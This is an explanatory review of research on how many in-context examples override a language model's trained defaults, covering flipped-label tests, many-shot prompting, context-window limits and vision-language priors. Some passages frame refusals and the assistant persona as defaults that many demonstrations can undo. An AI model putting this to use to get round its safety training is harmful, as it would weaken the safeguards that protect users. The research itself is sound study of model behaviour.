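# How many in-context examples it takes to override a language model's trained defaults

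## What counts as a default, a demonstration and an override

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Training gives it defaults, such as treating "positive" as a word of praise, refusing certain requests, and answering in the voice of a polite assistant. A user can override these defaults without retraining the model by filling the prompt with worked examples of a different behaviour. This takes anywhere from a few examples to many hundreds, depending on the default, the model, and how the experimenter decides that the default has been overridden. The usual measures can give very different results for the same model.

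### Where defaults come from

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) train small models this way in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* and write the objective as minimizing the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). The quantity being averaged is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. A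 lower NLL means the text is more likely under the model. Researchers also use NLL to track how far a prompt has moved a model.

Post-training then gives the model its assistant behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but only in the kind of responses its developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole responses, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model, and it continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to act as an assistant.

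A default is what the trained model does when the prompt contains no demonstrations. One default is to use words with their usual meanings, so the model labels the remark "the staff were lovely" as positive rather than negative. Another is refusal, as when a user asks for help reading a neighbour's email and the model declines. A persona is also a default, though a less visible one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, probe it by showing a model a statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get one's way, and asking whether it would say such a thing, Yes or No. In its ordinary character, which they call the neutral persona, the model answers No.

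Strictly, a default is the set of probabilities a model assigns to its possible responses, not a single response. If a model declines a request 98 times in 100, refusal is its most likely response, but the other two responses are also part of its default.

Defaults also change between versions of a model. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes OpenAI describing the model as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models", whereas the guidance for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, described a tendency towards lists and tables. The number of examples needed to override a default in one version may therefore not be the same in the next.

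### Demonstrations and in-context learning

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it responds, including any instructions from a developer and the earlier turns of a conversation. A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example inside it, usually an input together with the response to imitate. The following prompt has two demonstrations and then a question:

```
Review: "The soup arrived cold." Label: negative
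Review: "Lovely staff, and quick." Label: positive
Review: "I would not go back." Label:
```

A capable model continues with "negative", even though nobody has described the task to it and its weights haven't changed. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by the prompt alone. The change lasts only as long as the prompt, so a new conversation starts from the default.

Now suppose that someone swaps the labels on the first two lines. The demonstrations then point to "positive" for the third review, while what the model learned about the word in pretraining points to "negative". Researchers call this test flipped labels. It is about the clearest case of demonstrations working against a default, because the two predict opposite answers to the same question. Bigelow and colleagues run a version with three labels (Positive, Neutral and Negative), reassigned to sentences from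 a collection of financial text. Two swapped lines are weak evidence against the ordinary usage the model saw in pretraining, but many-shot prompts provide much more evidence, with dozens to thousands of demonstrations.

An override gets a model to produce a behaviour that it can already produce but seldom does. Much in-context learning does not do this. Google's *Long context* describes a Gemini model that learned to translate English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of sentences in the prompt. In that case, the prompt gave the model knowledge it lacked.

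Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that had a low starting probability but that a capable model could still carry out accurately. They picked persona questions partly because models learn these quickly, with the whole change visible within 128 demonstrations. That is a sensible way to get complete curves on a modest budget, but it means that counts below 128 in their work partly reflect the choice of task and are weak evidence of how many demonstrations it would take to override a more persistent default.

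### What the demonstrations compete with

The meaning of "positive" comes from pretraining, so it is as firmly fixed in a base model as in an assistant. Refusals and the assistant persona come largely from post-training. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to show which stage a default came from. If only the post-trained version shows the default, post-training is the likely source. Arora and colleagues make this comparison with the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

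The division is rough. Most people would reject a callous statement about using others, so a base model trained on what people write might lean towards rejecting it too. Post-training would then strengthen an existing tendency.

In the flipped-label test, demonstrations have to work against a meaning that a vast amount of text supports. In the persona test, by contrast, the pretraining data has usually included many examples of the unwanted character, in novels and on forums, and post-training has made that character less likely to appear. Arora and colleagues distinguish a model's prior over tasks, which is the probability it assigns to each task before any demonstration, from its knowledge of how to carry the task out. If post-training lowers only the prior, demonstrations can still bring the behaviour back.

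Written instructions in the same prompt, such as "answer in one sentence", are separate from the default. They are not part of the trained model, and whoever controls the prompt can delete them. An instruction may reinforce the default, oppose it, or repeat it. For example, according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI suggests that developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra revisit instructions like "be concise", since the newer model is already brief. That instruction opposed GPT-6 Astra's default but may have little effect on the newer model.

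If every prompt in a test opens with an instruction to behave well, the demonstrations have to override both the instruction and the model's default, so the number needed reflects both. A fair comparison keeps the instruction fixed or runs the test with and without it.

### Measuring an override

An override is the point at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default. Researchers do not always measure that point directly.

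The most intuitive measure is the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour. The experimenter runs the same prompt, say, 100 times, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and counts the responses that show it. The result is close to what a user would see in practice, but the method measures rare behaviours poorly. A behaviour with a probability of 0.01 has better than a one-in-three chance of never appearing in 100 samples, and one with a probability of 0.0001 will appear about once in 10,000 samples.

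The NLL avoids this problem. The experimenter chooses a response in advance, feeds it to the model after the prompt, and reads off the probability the model assigns to it. This takes only one pass and measures very small probabilities as clearly as large ones. Unlike sampling, it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

A third approach is to find the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour and the default are equally likely, or at even odds. This is simple to measure with Yes-or-No questions, for which Bigelow and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the two words directly.

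The table shows how the measures correspond in the simplest case, a one-word answer where the only alternative is the default. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Probability of the demonstrated answer | NLL | Expected count in 100 samples | Odds against the default |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.01 | 1 to 9,999 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 1 to 99 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 1 to 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50 | 1 to 1 |
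| 0.9 | 0.11 | 90 | 9 to 1 |

Suppose that a batch of demonstrations raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The NLL halves, because 0.0001 is 0.01 squared. This is the largest NLL step in the table, and someone looking at it would conclude that the demonstrations are working very well. Someone reading 100 sampled responses would probably see one instance or none, and conclude that nothing has happened. Both would be right about their own measure, but the default would still be 99 times as likely. When the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the NLL falls by only about 0.6, but 40 more responses in every 100 change.

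As demonstrations are added, NLL can fall steadily for a long stretch before any user would notice a difference. This matters when reading fitted curves, including the power law that relates NLL to the number of demonstrations. The choice of scale also affects how large a fitted curve's errors appear. Arora and colleagues score their fits on raw probabilities instead of NLL. If a curve predicts 0.01 where the true value is 0.0001, it is off by less than 0.01 on the probability scale but by 4.6 on the NLL scale.

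The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 50-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 0.005. The model may be almost certain to show the behaviour and still be unlikely to use those exact words. A high negative log-likelihood for one fixed response is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its default, unless the response is a single word or the experimenter divides the negative log-likelihood by the response's length.

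The demonstrated behaviour and the default can have even odds while each has a probability below 0.5. For example, each could have a probability of 0.4, with other behaviours making up the remaining 0.2. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their model by defining the alternative as everything other than the target behaviour, so even odds means a probability of exactly 0.5.

Averages can also mislead. Each of their persona sets has 1,000 questions, and the answer that fits the persona is Yes for half of them and No for the other half. A model that answered Yes to everything would therefore average 50%, which would make it look as if it were about to switch to the persona. The later part of the curve distinguishes the two cases, because only a model that has taken up the persona can climb from 50% towards 100%.

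Despite these problems, even odds is the most useful of the three criteria for measuring how many examples an override takes. Bigelow and colleagues describe behaviour in many-shot tests as changing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. The change is typically steepest around a probability of 0.5, so adding or removing a few demonstrations makes the most difference there. The number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds is the crossover point N*, which later formulas try to predict.

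### How many demonstrations fit

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, so it limits how many demonstrations can fit in a prompt. A demonstration of about 270 tokens is, by Google's conversion, a question and answer of some 160 to 215 words together. A window of 4,000 tokens holds about 15 demonstrations of that length, and a window of a million holds about 3,700. Google gives 8,000 tokens as the limit of earlier models, followed by 32,000 and 128,000. Those windows hold roughly 30, 120 and 470 demonstrations.

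The number of demonstrations that fit in a context window depends as much on their length as on the window's size. The first restaurant review above is about 12 tokens by the four-character rule, so a 4,000-token window would hold over 300 like it, and a million-token window more than 80,000. If overriding a default takes 200 demonstrations, the smaller window can hold enough short labelled reviews but far too few full exchanges.

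Leading models now ordinarily have a context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has 200,000, enough for about 740 demonstrations of 270 tokens each. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of that month's releases, gives 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and a million for all four of Google's Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Some vendors advertise larger windows, though there may be no independent evidence for them. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) claims 4 million tokens, enough for about 14,800 demonstrations. Windows have not grown steadily, since Google had already given all developers a 2-million-token window with an older model, as it announced in *Gemini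 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*.

The advertised context window slightly overstates the room for demonstrations, because the response often has to fit in it too. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, which lowers the limit to about 3,400 demonstrations. Gemini 4 Neon's million-token window also covers input and output combined, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

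A demonstration can fit into the context window and still have no effect. Google cautions that its models retrieve a single piece of information from a long prompt more reliably than several. This warning does not apply directly, because retrieval is a different task from picking up a pattern that hundreds of examples share, but it is a reason to measure the effect of the thousandth demonstration rather than assume it.

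Cost also limits the number of demonstrations, though less strictly. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, or about 1,000 demonstrations of 270 tokens each. At the doubled rate, a prompt of the maximum length costs around $18 before any discount for reusing cached text, and tracing a full curve takes many prompts.

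## Early tests with a handful of examples, 2020 to 2023

Until 2023, most prompts contained no more than a few dozen examples. Researchers first used examples to improve performance on ordinary tasks, and gradually began to test whether examples could override what a model had learned in training. Several of their conclusions turned out to depend on the small number of examples or on the models of the time.

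### GPT-3 and the few-example prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, made the few-example prompt a standard tool. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on more than two dozen language datasets with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as its 2,048-token window would hold, typically 10 to 100.

Examples usually helped, and much of the gain came from the first few. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full prompt, so the first example added more than all the others combined. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

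Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from scratch from the examples in its prompt or recognized one from its training. They suspected that this varied by task. Translation has to come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs can hardly teach a language, but a model might learn to unscramble words from the prompt alone. The examples don't conflict with the training in either case. A trivia question has the same right answer whether the model relies on the examples or on its training, so GPT-3's scores don't indicate how many examples it would take to make the model answer differently.

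### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with labels drawn at random from the possible ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt.

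Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Using more than eight demonstrations helped little, whether the labels were right or random. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model the kind of text it will be given, the available labels and the answer format. The model then matches texts to labels largely using what it learned in training.

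Random labels only weakly test a model's default. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so the prompt never consistently supports the opposite answer. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, which in a two-label task amounts to the flipped-label test. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% of its classification performance but still did better than with no examples. This is probably because the wrong examples conveyed the topic and format without shifting the meaning of the labels.

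Later work found that random labels can reduce accuracy more than the original experiment suggested. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the experiment on three newer model families, LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon, using every number of demonstrations that fit in the context window. With 140 demonstrations from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, random labels lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 model by 34.8 points. The drop was 6.8 points for Falcon 7B, a much smaller model with room for only 67 demonstrations.

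Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the first experiment found such a small loss of accuracy. It mostly used 16 demonstrations, and the damage from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly. On some tasks the models may have been close to guessing anyway, so they had little accuracy to lose. The experiment also measured whether answers were right or wrong instead of measuring probabilities. When Kossen and colleagues randomized a growing share of the film-review labels, the probability that LLaMa-2 70B gave to the correct label dropped as soon as a fifth of the labels were random, but its accuracy barely moved until the share reached about 60%.

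### Examples that agree with the default

On reasoning problems, a model may not need even a handful of examples. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on eight benchmarks, most of them arithmetic word problems. Earlier researchers had generally written seven or eight demonstrations for each benchmark. Keeping just one of those demonstrations, chosen at random, lowered accuracy by only 0 to 7 points.

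Most of the questions were easy enough that nearly any example would do. For about 58% of the questions in a commonsense set, the model answered correctly with at least six of the available demonstrations, each used alone. Only 8% of the questions had at most one demonstration that worked.

Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was about 83% with a single well-chosen example and about 60% with a full prompt. They counted an example as well chosen for a question if the model had already answered that question correctly with it, so choosing one requires knowing the correct answer. The 83% is therefore closer to a score for eight attempts at each question than to what a user could get from one. The same selection helps to explain their finding that adding more of these "positive" examples lowered accuracy. Accuracy with the first one is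 100% by construction, so adding more could not raise it.

These tests provide little evidence about overriding a default. A worked sum in the prompt shows the model that it should do arithmetic and how to format its answer, and the correct answer is the one its training already favours. Such examples select a task the model already knows, and one example may be enough to do that.

Examples that contradict a default have to outweigh what the model learned in training. If the examples and the training support the same answer, needing only a few examples doesn't show that the default is weak.

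A film review with a flipped label still indicates that the task is to judge sentiment, which the model can already do, but it also contradicts the label's usual meaning. For GPT-J, 16 examples were apparently enough to select the task but not to override the labels' usual meanings.

### The flipped-label test

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this conflict directly in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They used six tasks with two labels each, including sentiment, hate speech, and whether two questions mean the same thing. Every prompt had 16 demonstrations per label, or 32 in all. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt, from none to all, and asked the model to label 100 new examples from each task.

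The answers were scored against the ordinary labels, so a model that ignored the reversed labels in the demonstrations would keep its usual accuracy, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%. A score well below 50% shows that the demonstrations overrode the model's default. A model that normally scores 90% would score 10% if it reversed every answer.

| Models | Parameters | Average accuracy with every label flipped |
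|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | Around 50% at the lowest |
| PaLM (Google, base models) | 8 to 540 billion | 31% at the lowest |
| Flan-PaLM (PaLM after instruction tuning) | 8 to 540 billion | No lower than guessing |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Unpublished | 22.5%, down from 90.3% |

The smaller models in each family mostly stayed at or above 50%, while the larger ones fell well below it. This was somewhat surprising, because a larger model presumably has a firmer grasp of what "positive" means and so has more to overcome. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior meaning emerges with scale.

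The evidence that size itself matters is weaker than that conclusion suggests. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but did not flip its predictions. The paper classed it with the small models because it behaved like them, which makes the rule partly circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 and its related models. The PaLM models were the only ones that differed from each other in size alone.

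Because every prompt contained 32 demonstrations, the test can show whether a model's crossover point lies above or below 32, but not where it is. A model that "cannot override" its defaults in these results might do so with more than 32 examples, or might not do so with any number.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", to separate learning a new rule from unlearning an old one. The model still had to work out from the examples which label went with which kind of text, but it had no earlier meaning to overcome. Models almost always did better than with flipped labels, so much of the difficulty with flipped labels came from the conflict with their earlier meaning. The largest difference was 74 points, for a mid-sized OpenAI model on film reviews.

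Kossen and colleagues found further evidence for this with a task that no model could have seen in training. They collected 109 private messages that two of them had exchanged and had models identify the writer of each. The models learned to do this from examples, and swapping the two names made very little difference to accuracy because there was no trained default to contradict.

Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, improved the models' ability to learn new label meanings from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meanings more. On the "foo" and "bar" labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat the untuned PaLM 8B by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model of any size scored below chance.

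That is hard to reconcile with text-davinci-002, which had also been instruction-tuned, yet its answers flipped the most of any model. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two. They based their finding about instruction tuning on the PaLM pairs, which allow a much cleaner comparison.

### Whether the old meaning gives way completely

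Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim that large models override what they learned in pretraining. They ran flipped-label tests on nine tasks, with anywhere from no demonstrations to a full context window. To save compute, they recorded the probability the model gave to each label in the prompt, so a single pass measured the effect of one example, two examples, and so on. For tasks with more than two labels, they rotated the labels, so "world" news became "sports" and "sports" became "business".

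The table gives some of the results, showing how many points lower accuracy was with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. On these tasks, 45 to 140 demonstrations fit in LLaMa-2's context and 25 to 67 in Falcon's. The standard errors range from about 1 to 7 points.

| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 34 | −3 | 26 | 47 |
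| LLaMa-2 70B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Falcon 40B | 15 | 17 | 20 | 58 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 29 | 30 | 53 | 49 |

On film reviews, LLaMa-2 70B followed flipped labels almost as accurately as ordinary ones, so by the even-odds standard the examples had overridden its default. But its answers were still less certain with the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. The gap in entropy had stopped closing by the end of the context window, which they took to mean that pretraining leaves a preference that examples can't remove.

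Wei and colleagues in effect tested whether the model chose the new label more often than the old one, while Kossen and colleagues tested whether it assigned as much confidence to the new meaning as it had to the old. By Wei and colleagues' standard, the LLaMa-2 70B results support their claim that large models can override a default, at least on some tasks.

The task matters at least as much as the model. Even the largest LLaMa-2 model did badly when the news topics were rotated, but the labels for subjective and objective sentences were easy to flip in all three sizes of LLaMa-2. Wei and colleagues had found the same for every model they tried on that task and could not explain why. Perhaps models only weakly associate those two labels with their usual meanings. The Falcon results also fit the PaLM finding, since the instruction-tuned version was harder to flip on three of the four tasks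 and about the same on news.

The claim that a model's trained preference is permanent was an extrapolation, because context windows held at most 4,096 tokens. Later researchers have extended the tests to hundreds of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues got a model to adopt flipped sentiment labels, though this took substantially more examples than their persona tests did.

Researchers still disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples alone. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot, because the label words stay tied to their usual meanings. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on classification tasks, with learning curves of the same general shape as those of the other models tested. Some of the disagreement may arise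 because a learning curve can rise with more examples without passing 50%.

The problem also persists on reasoning tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads a series of steps and judges whether they lead back to the starting point, but has to answer No when they do and Yes when they don't. Examples in the prompt worked badly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

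## Hundreds and thousands of examples on ordinary tasks, from 2024

The flipped-label tests of 2023 stopped at about 140 demonstrations. Within a year, longer context windows let researchers fit much of a training set into a prompt. Performance on many ordinary tasks kept improving well past the first few dozen examples, although some models get worse as the prompt grows. Researchers could also test whether several hundred contrary examples would override a label meaning that 30 or 100 had not.

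### Prompts the size of a training set

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model did better with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations than with a few, both at classification and at tasks that require a written answer.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found much the same with small open models. They tested a version of Llama-2 7B, adapted to read 80,000 tokens, on five classification datasets. In one of these, Banking-77, the model sorts a bank customer's message into one of 77 categories, such as "top up failed". Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets, and accuracy continued to rise past 2,000.

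This gain comes mostly from the examples supplying information the model lacks, and little of it comes from overriding a default. A model has no strong tendency to put a message about a failed payment in one of 77 categories rather than another. Stronger models need less of this information. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from a dataset with 151 categories, accuracy levelled off early. Part of the improvement came from the models no longer answering with categories that weren't on the list.

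Bertsch and colleagues also tested how a long prompt helps. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The researchers restricted attention so that each demonstration could draw only on the first block of the prompt and on its near neighbours, while the final question could still draw on everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal performance on Banking-77. They concluded that the model mainly looks up demonstrations that resemble the question and gains little from relating distant demonstrations to each other.

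Their comparison of selection methods supports this. With one demonstration on Banking-77, choosing the example most similar to each question beat choosing at random by 51.5 points. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was 4.9 points, presumably because a random set that large already contains something similar to most questions.

If models work this way, flipped labels may not have to change what a word means to the model in general, because it could find a similar review in the prompt and copy its label. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) provides some evidence for this from models that take both images and text. It tested them on yes-or-no questions, with the answers flipped in eight demonstrations. The small models largely ignored the flip when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but when the demonstrations were chosen because their text resembled the question, accuracy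 fell well below 50% in all the small models, meaning most answers had flipped. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did not give flipped answers, so similarity doesn't guarantee an override.

### Flipped labels in longer prompts

Bigelow and colleagues took their three-label test on financial sentences from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that accuracy with rotated labels approached accuracy with ordinary labels as they added demonstrations. They concluded that many examples, unlike a few, can override a bias from pretraining.

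This result is the most direct evidence against the 2023 claim that examples can't fully displace a label's meaning. It addresses only part of that claim, because Kossen and colleagues had already seen accuracy catch up on some tasks and based their case on the model's remaining uncertainty. The result also comes from only one strong model.

The evidence for small models is needlessly confusing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with one to eight flipped demonstrations and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model, even one that flipped every label.

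The paper's other measurements are more informative. With eight flipped demonstrations from SST-2, the film-review set, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, and 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. A model answering at random would score about the same. Accuracy on sentiment fell by only 5 to 10 points after one demonstration but by more than 40 after eight, so it might well have fallen further with more demonstrations.

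On news topics, where there are more than two labels, the same model's answers matched the ordinary labels 43.9% of the time and the flipped ones only 20.8% of the time, so more than a third matched neither. The examples had weakened the default without replacing it with the demonstrated behaviour, and measuring only ordinary accuracy would not distinguish those two outcomes.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that when every example in a few-example prompt had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in models of up to 8 billion parameters. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words. It is apparently much easier to restrict which words a model answers with than to teach it a new rule for choosing among them.

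### When more examples stop helping

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open models on 21 tasks, with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily as the prompt grew. Summarization improved more slowly, and translation hardly changed. Mathematics improved only in the stronger models, and only when the examples included step-by-step solutions.

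They then removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the question or the 10% least similar. On classification tasks, removing the most similar ones hurt performance more, which is consistent with the idea that models look up close matches. On mathematics and summarization, the choice made almost no difference, so any benefit had to come from the examples as a whole.

Performance started to decline much earlier on this second group of tasks. Many models did poorly on prompts of only 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, and every model got worse between 32,000 and 128,000. On the look-up tasks, all the models improved up to 16,000 tokens. The Mistral and Jamba models declined after 32,000 and the Llama 3.1 models after 64,000, while GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, was still improving. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B had some of the biggest losses despite their size.

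Zou and colleagues counted 286 to 653 worked mathematics problems in a window of 128,000 tokens, depending on the type of problem. Many models began to do worse on mathematics at an eighth of that length, or about 36 to 82 problems. The researchers repeated examples when a dataset ran out, so the end of some curves shows the effect of repetition rather than of new examples.

Other researchers have found that performance peaks at a few hundred demonstrations. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with 256 demonstrations and 73% with 512. Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 78% with 256 demonstrations on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and then slowly declined. These drops are small, and a different sample of demonstrations might shift the peak. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect.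 Performance rose, peaked and then fell in every model tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 demonstrations, though a 14-billion-parameter model declined less than a 7-billion-parameter one.

Poor examples can't explain all of this. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes an experiment in which lengthening a prompt with high-quality material improved accuracy at first, then lowered it below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. The paper concludes that length alone can cause the decline, and suggests that demonstrations can also distract a model from the problem.

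Bertsch and colleagues disagree about how common such declines are. Accuracy rose or levelled off on nearly all their datasets and never fell significantly with more examples. They point out that where others had reported declines, the models often scored close to zero from the start or already got worse between the first example and the tenth. Their own datasets were mostly classification tasks with many labels, which benefit most from a long list of examples to search.

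These declines seem better explained by how the models handle long text, since different models given the same tasks peak at different lengths. The advertised context window is rarely the cause, because most declines begin well inside it. The task also affects how early a decline begins.

This complicates the flipped-label test. If accuracy on the ordinary labels falls as flipped examples accumulate, the examples may be overriding the default, or the model may be performing worse because the prompt is long. Testing a second prompt with the same number of correctly labelled examples can distinguish the two. Counting how many answers match the flipped label also helps, because there is no reason for errors caused by prompt length to favour that label.

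### Images that contradict what a model expects

A vision-language model often answers "two" when shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible. The model may be unable to count the legs, or it may be relying on what it learned about birds in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used worked examples to distinguish between these explanations. If a few examples correct the answer, the model was already able to count the legs.

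The researchers built five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. The main test had 650 ordinary images and 510 edited ones, such as a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people checked each image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both gave that answer.

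Wang and colleagues gave each prompt 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations and represented every possible answer about equally where the number allowed. They also balanced ordinary and edited images where possible, so only about half the demonstrations contradicted what the model would expect. They averaged the results for each number over ten different sets of demonstrations.

Across Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 235 billion parameters, accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32. The gains were mostly on the edited images. With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter model improved by 27.2 points on edited images and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, since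 learning the format should have helped with both kinds of image.

The table shows the change in accuracy on edited images, in points, between no demonstrations and 16.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Sign shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
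| Spatial relation | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The individual figures need some caution because the paper's appendix shows the 32-billion-parameter model rising from 70.0% to 96.7% on edited colour images, a gain of 26.7 points instead of 15.3. But the difference between the two smaller models and the two larger ones is too consistent to depend on one such entry.

A gain in accuracy is not always an override in the even-odds sense. Summing the paper's paired results gives Qwen3-VL 32B an accuracy of about 61% on the edited images without demonstrations and 76% with 16, so on average it was already past even odds before seeing any. Leg counting is the harder test. With the same 16 demonstrations, Qwen's accuracy on edited images rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, while that of Gemma-4 31B, a Google model of similar size, rose from 21.3% to 70.1%. Only Gemma passed 50%, though some of the remaining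 errors may be miscounts rather than the expected number.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reinforce the default by putting a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question. This lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the counting task, across ordinary and edited images, from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 demonstrations, the model still reached 51.0%, close to its 53.7% without the sentence.

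The researchers looked at the tokens that represent the image to see what the demonstrations change inside the model. Qwen3-VL turns each picture into 256 tokens. Two analysis tools, logit lens and LatentLens, find the words that each token's internal representation most resembles. In the peacock picture, some tokens resemble "peacock", which points towards the expected answer, and others resemble "legs", which the model needs to count. With 16 demonstrations, all four models examined paid less attention to the first kind and more to the second.

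That alone doesn't prove the "peacock" tokens cause the mistake, so Wang and colleagues gave the model no demonstrations and blocked it from attending to those tokens while it wrote its answer. For comparison, they blocked the same number of unrelated image tokens chosen at random. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary and edited images combined.

| Model and task | No change | Random tokens blocked | Expectation tokens blocked | 16 demonstrations |
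|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B, counting | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
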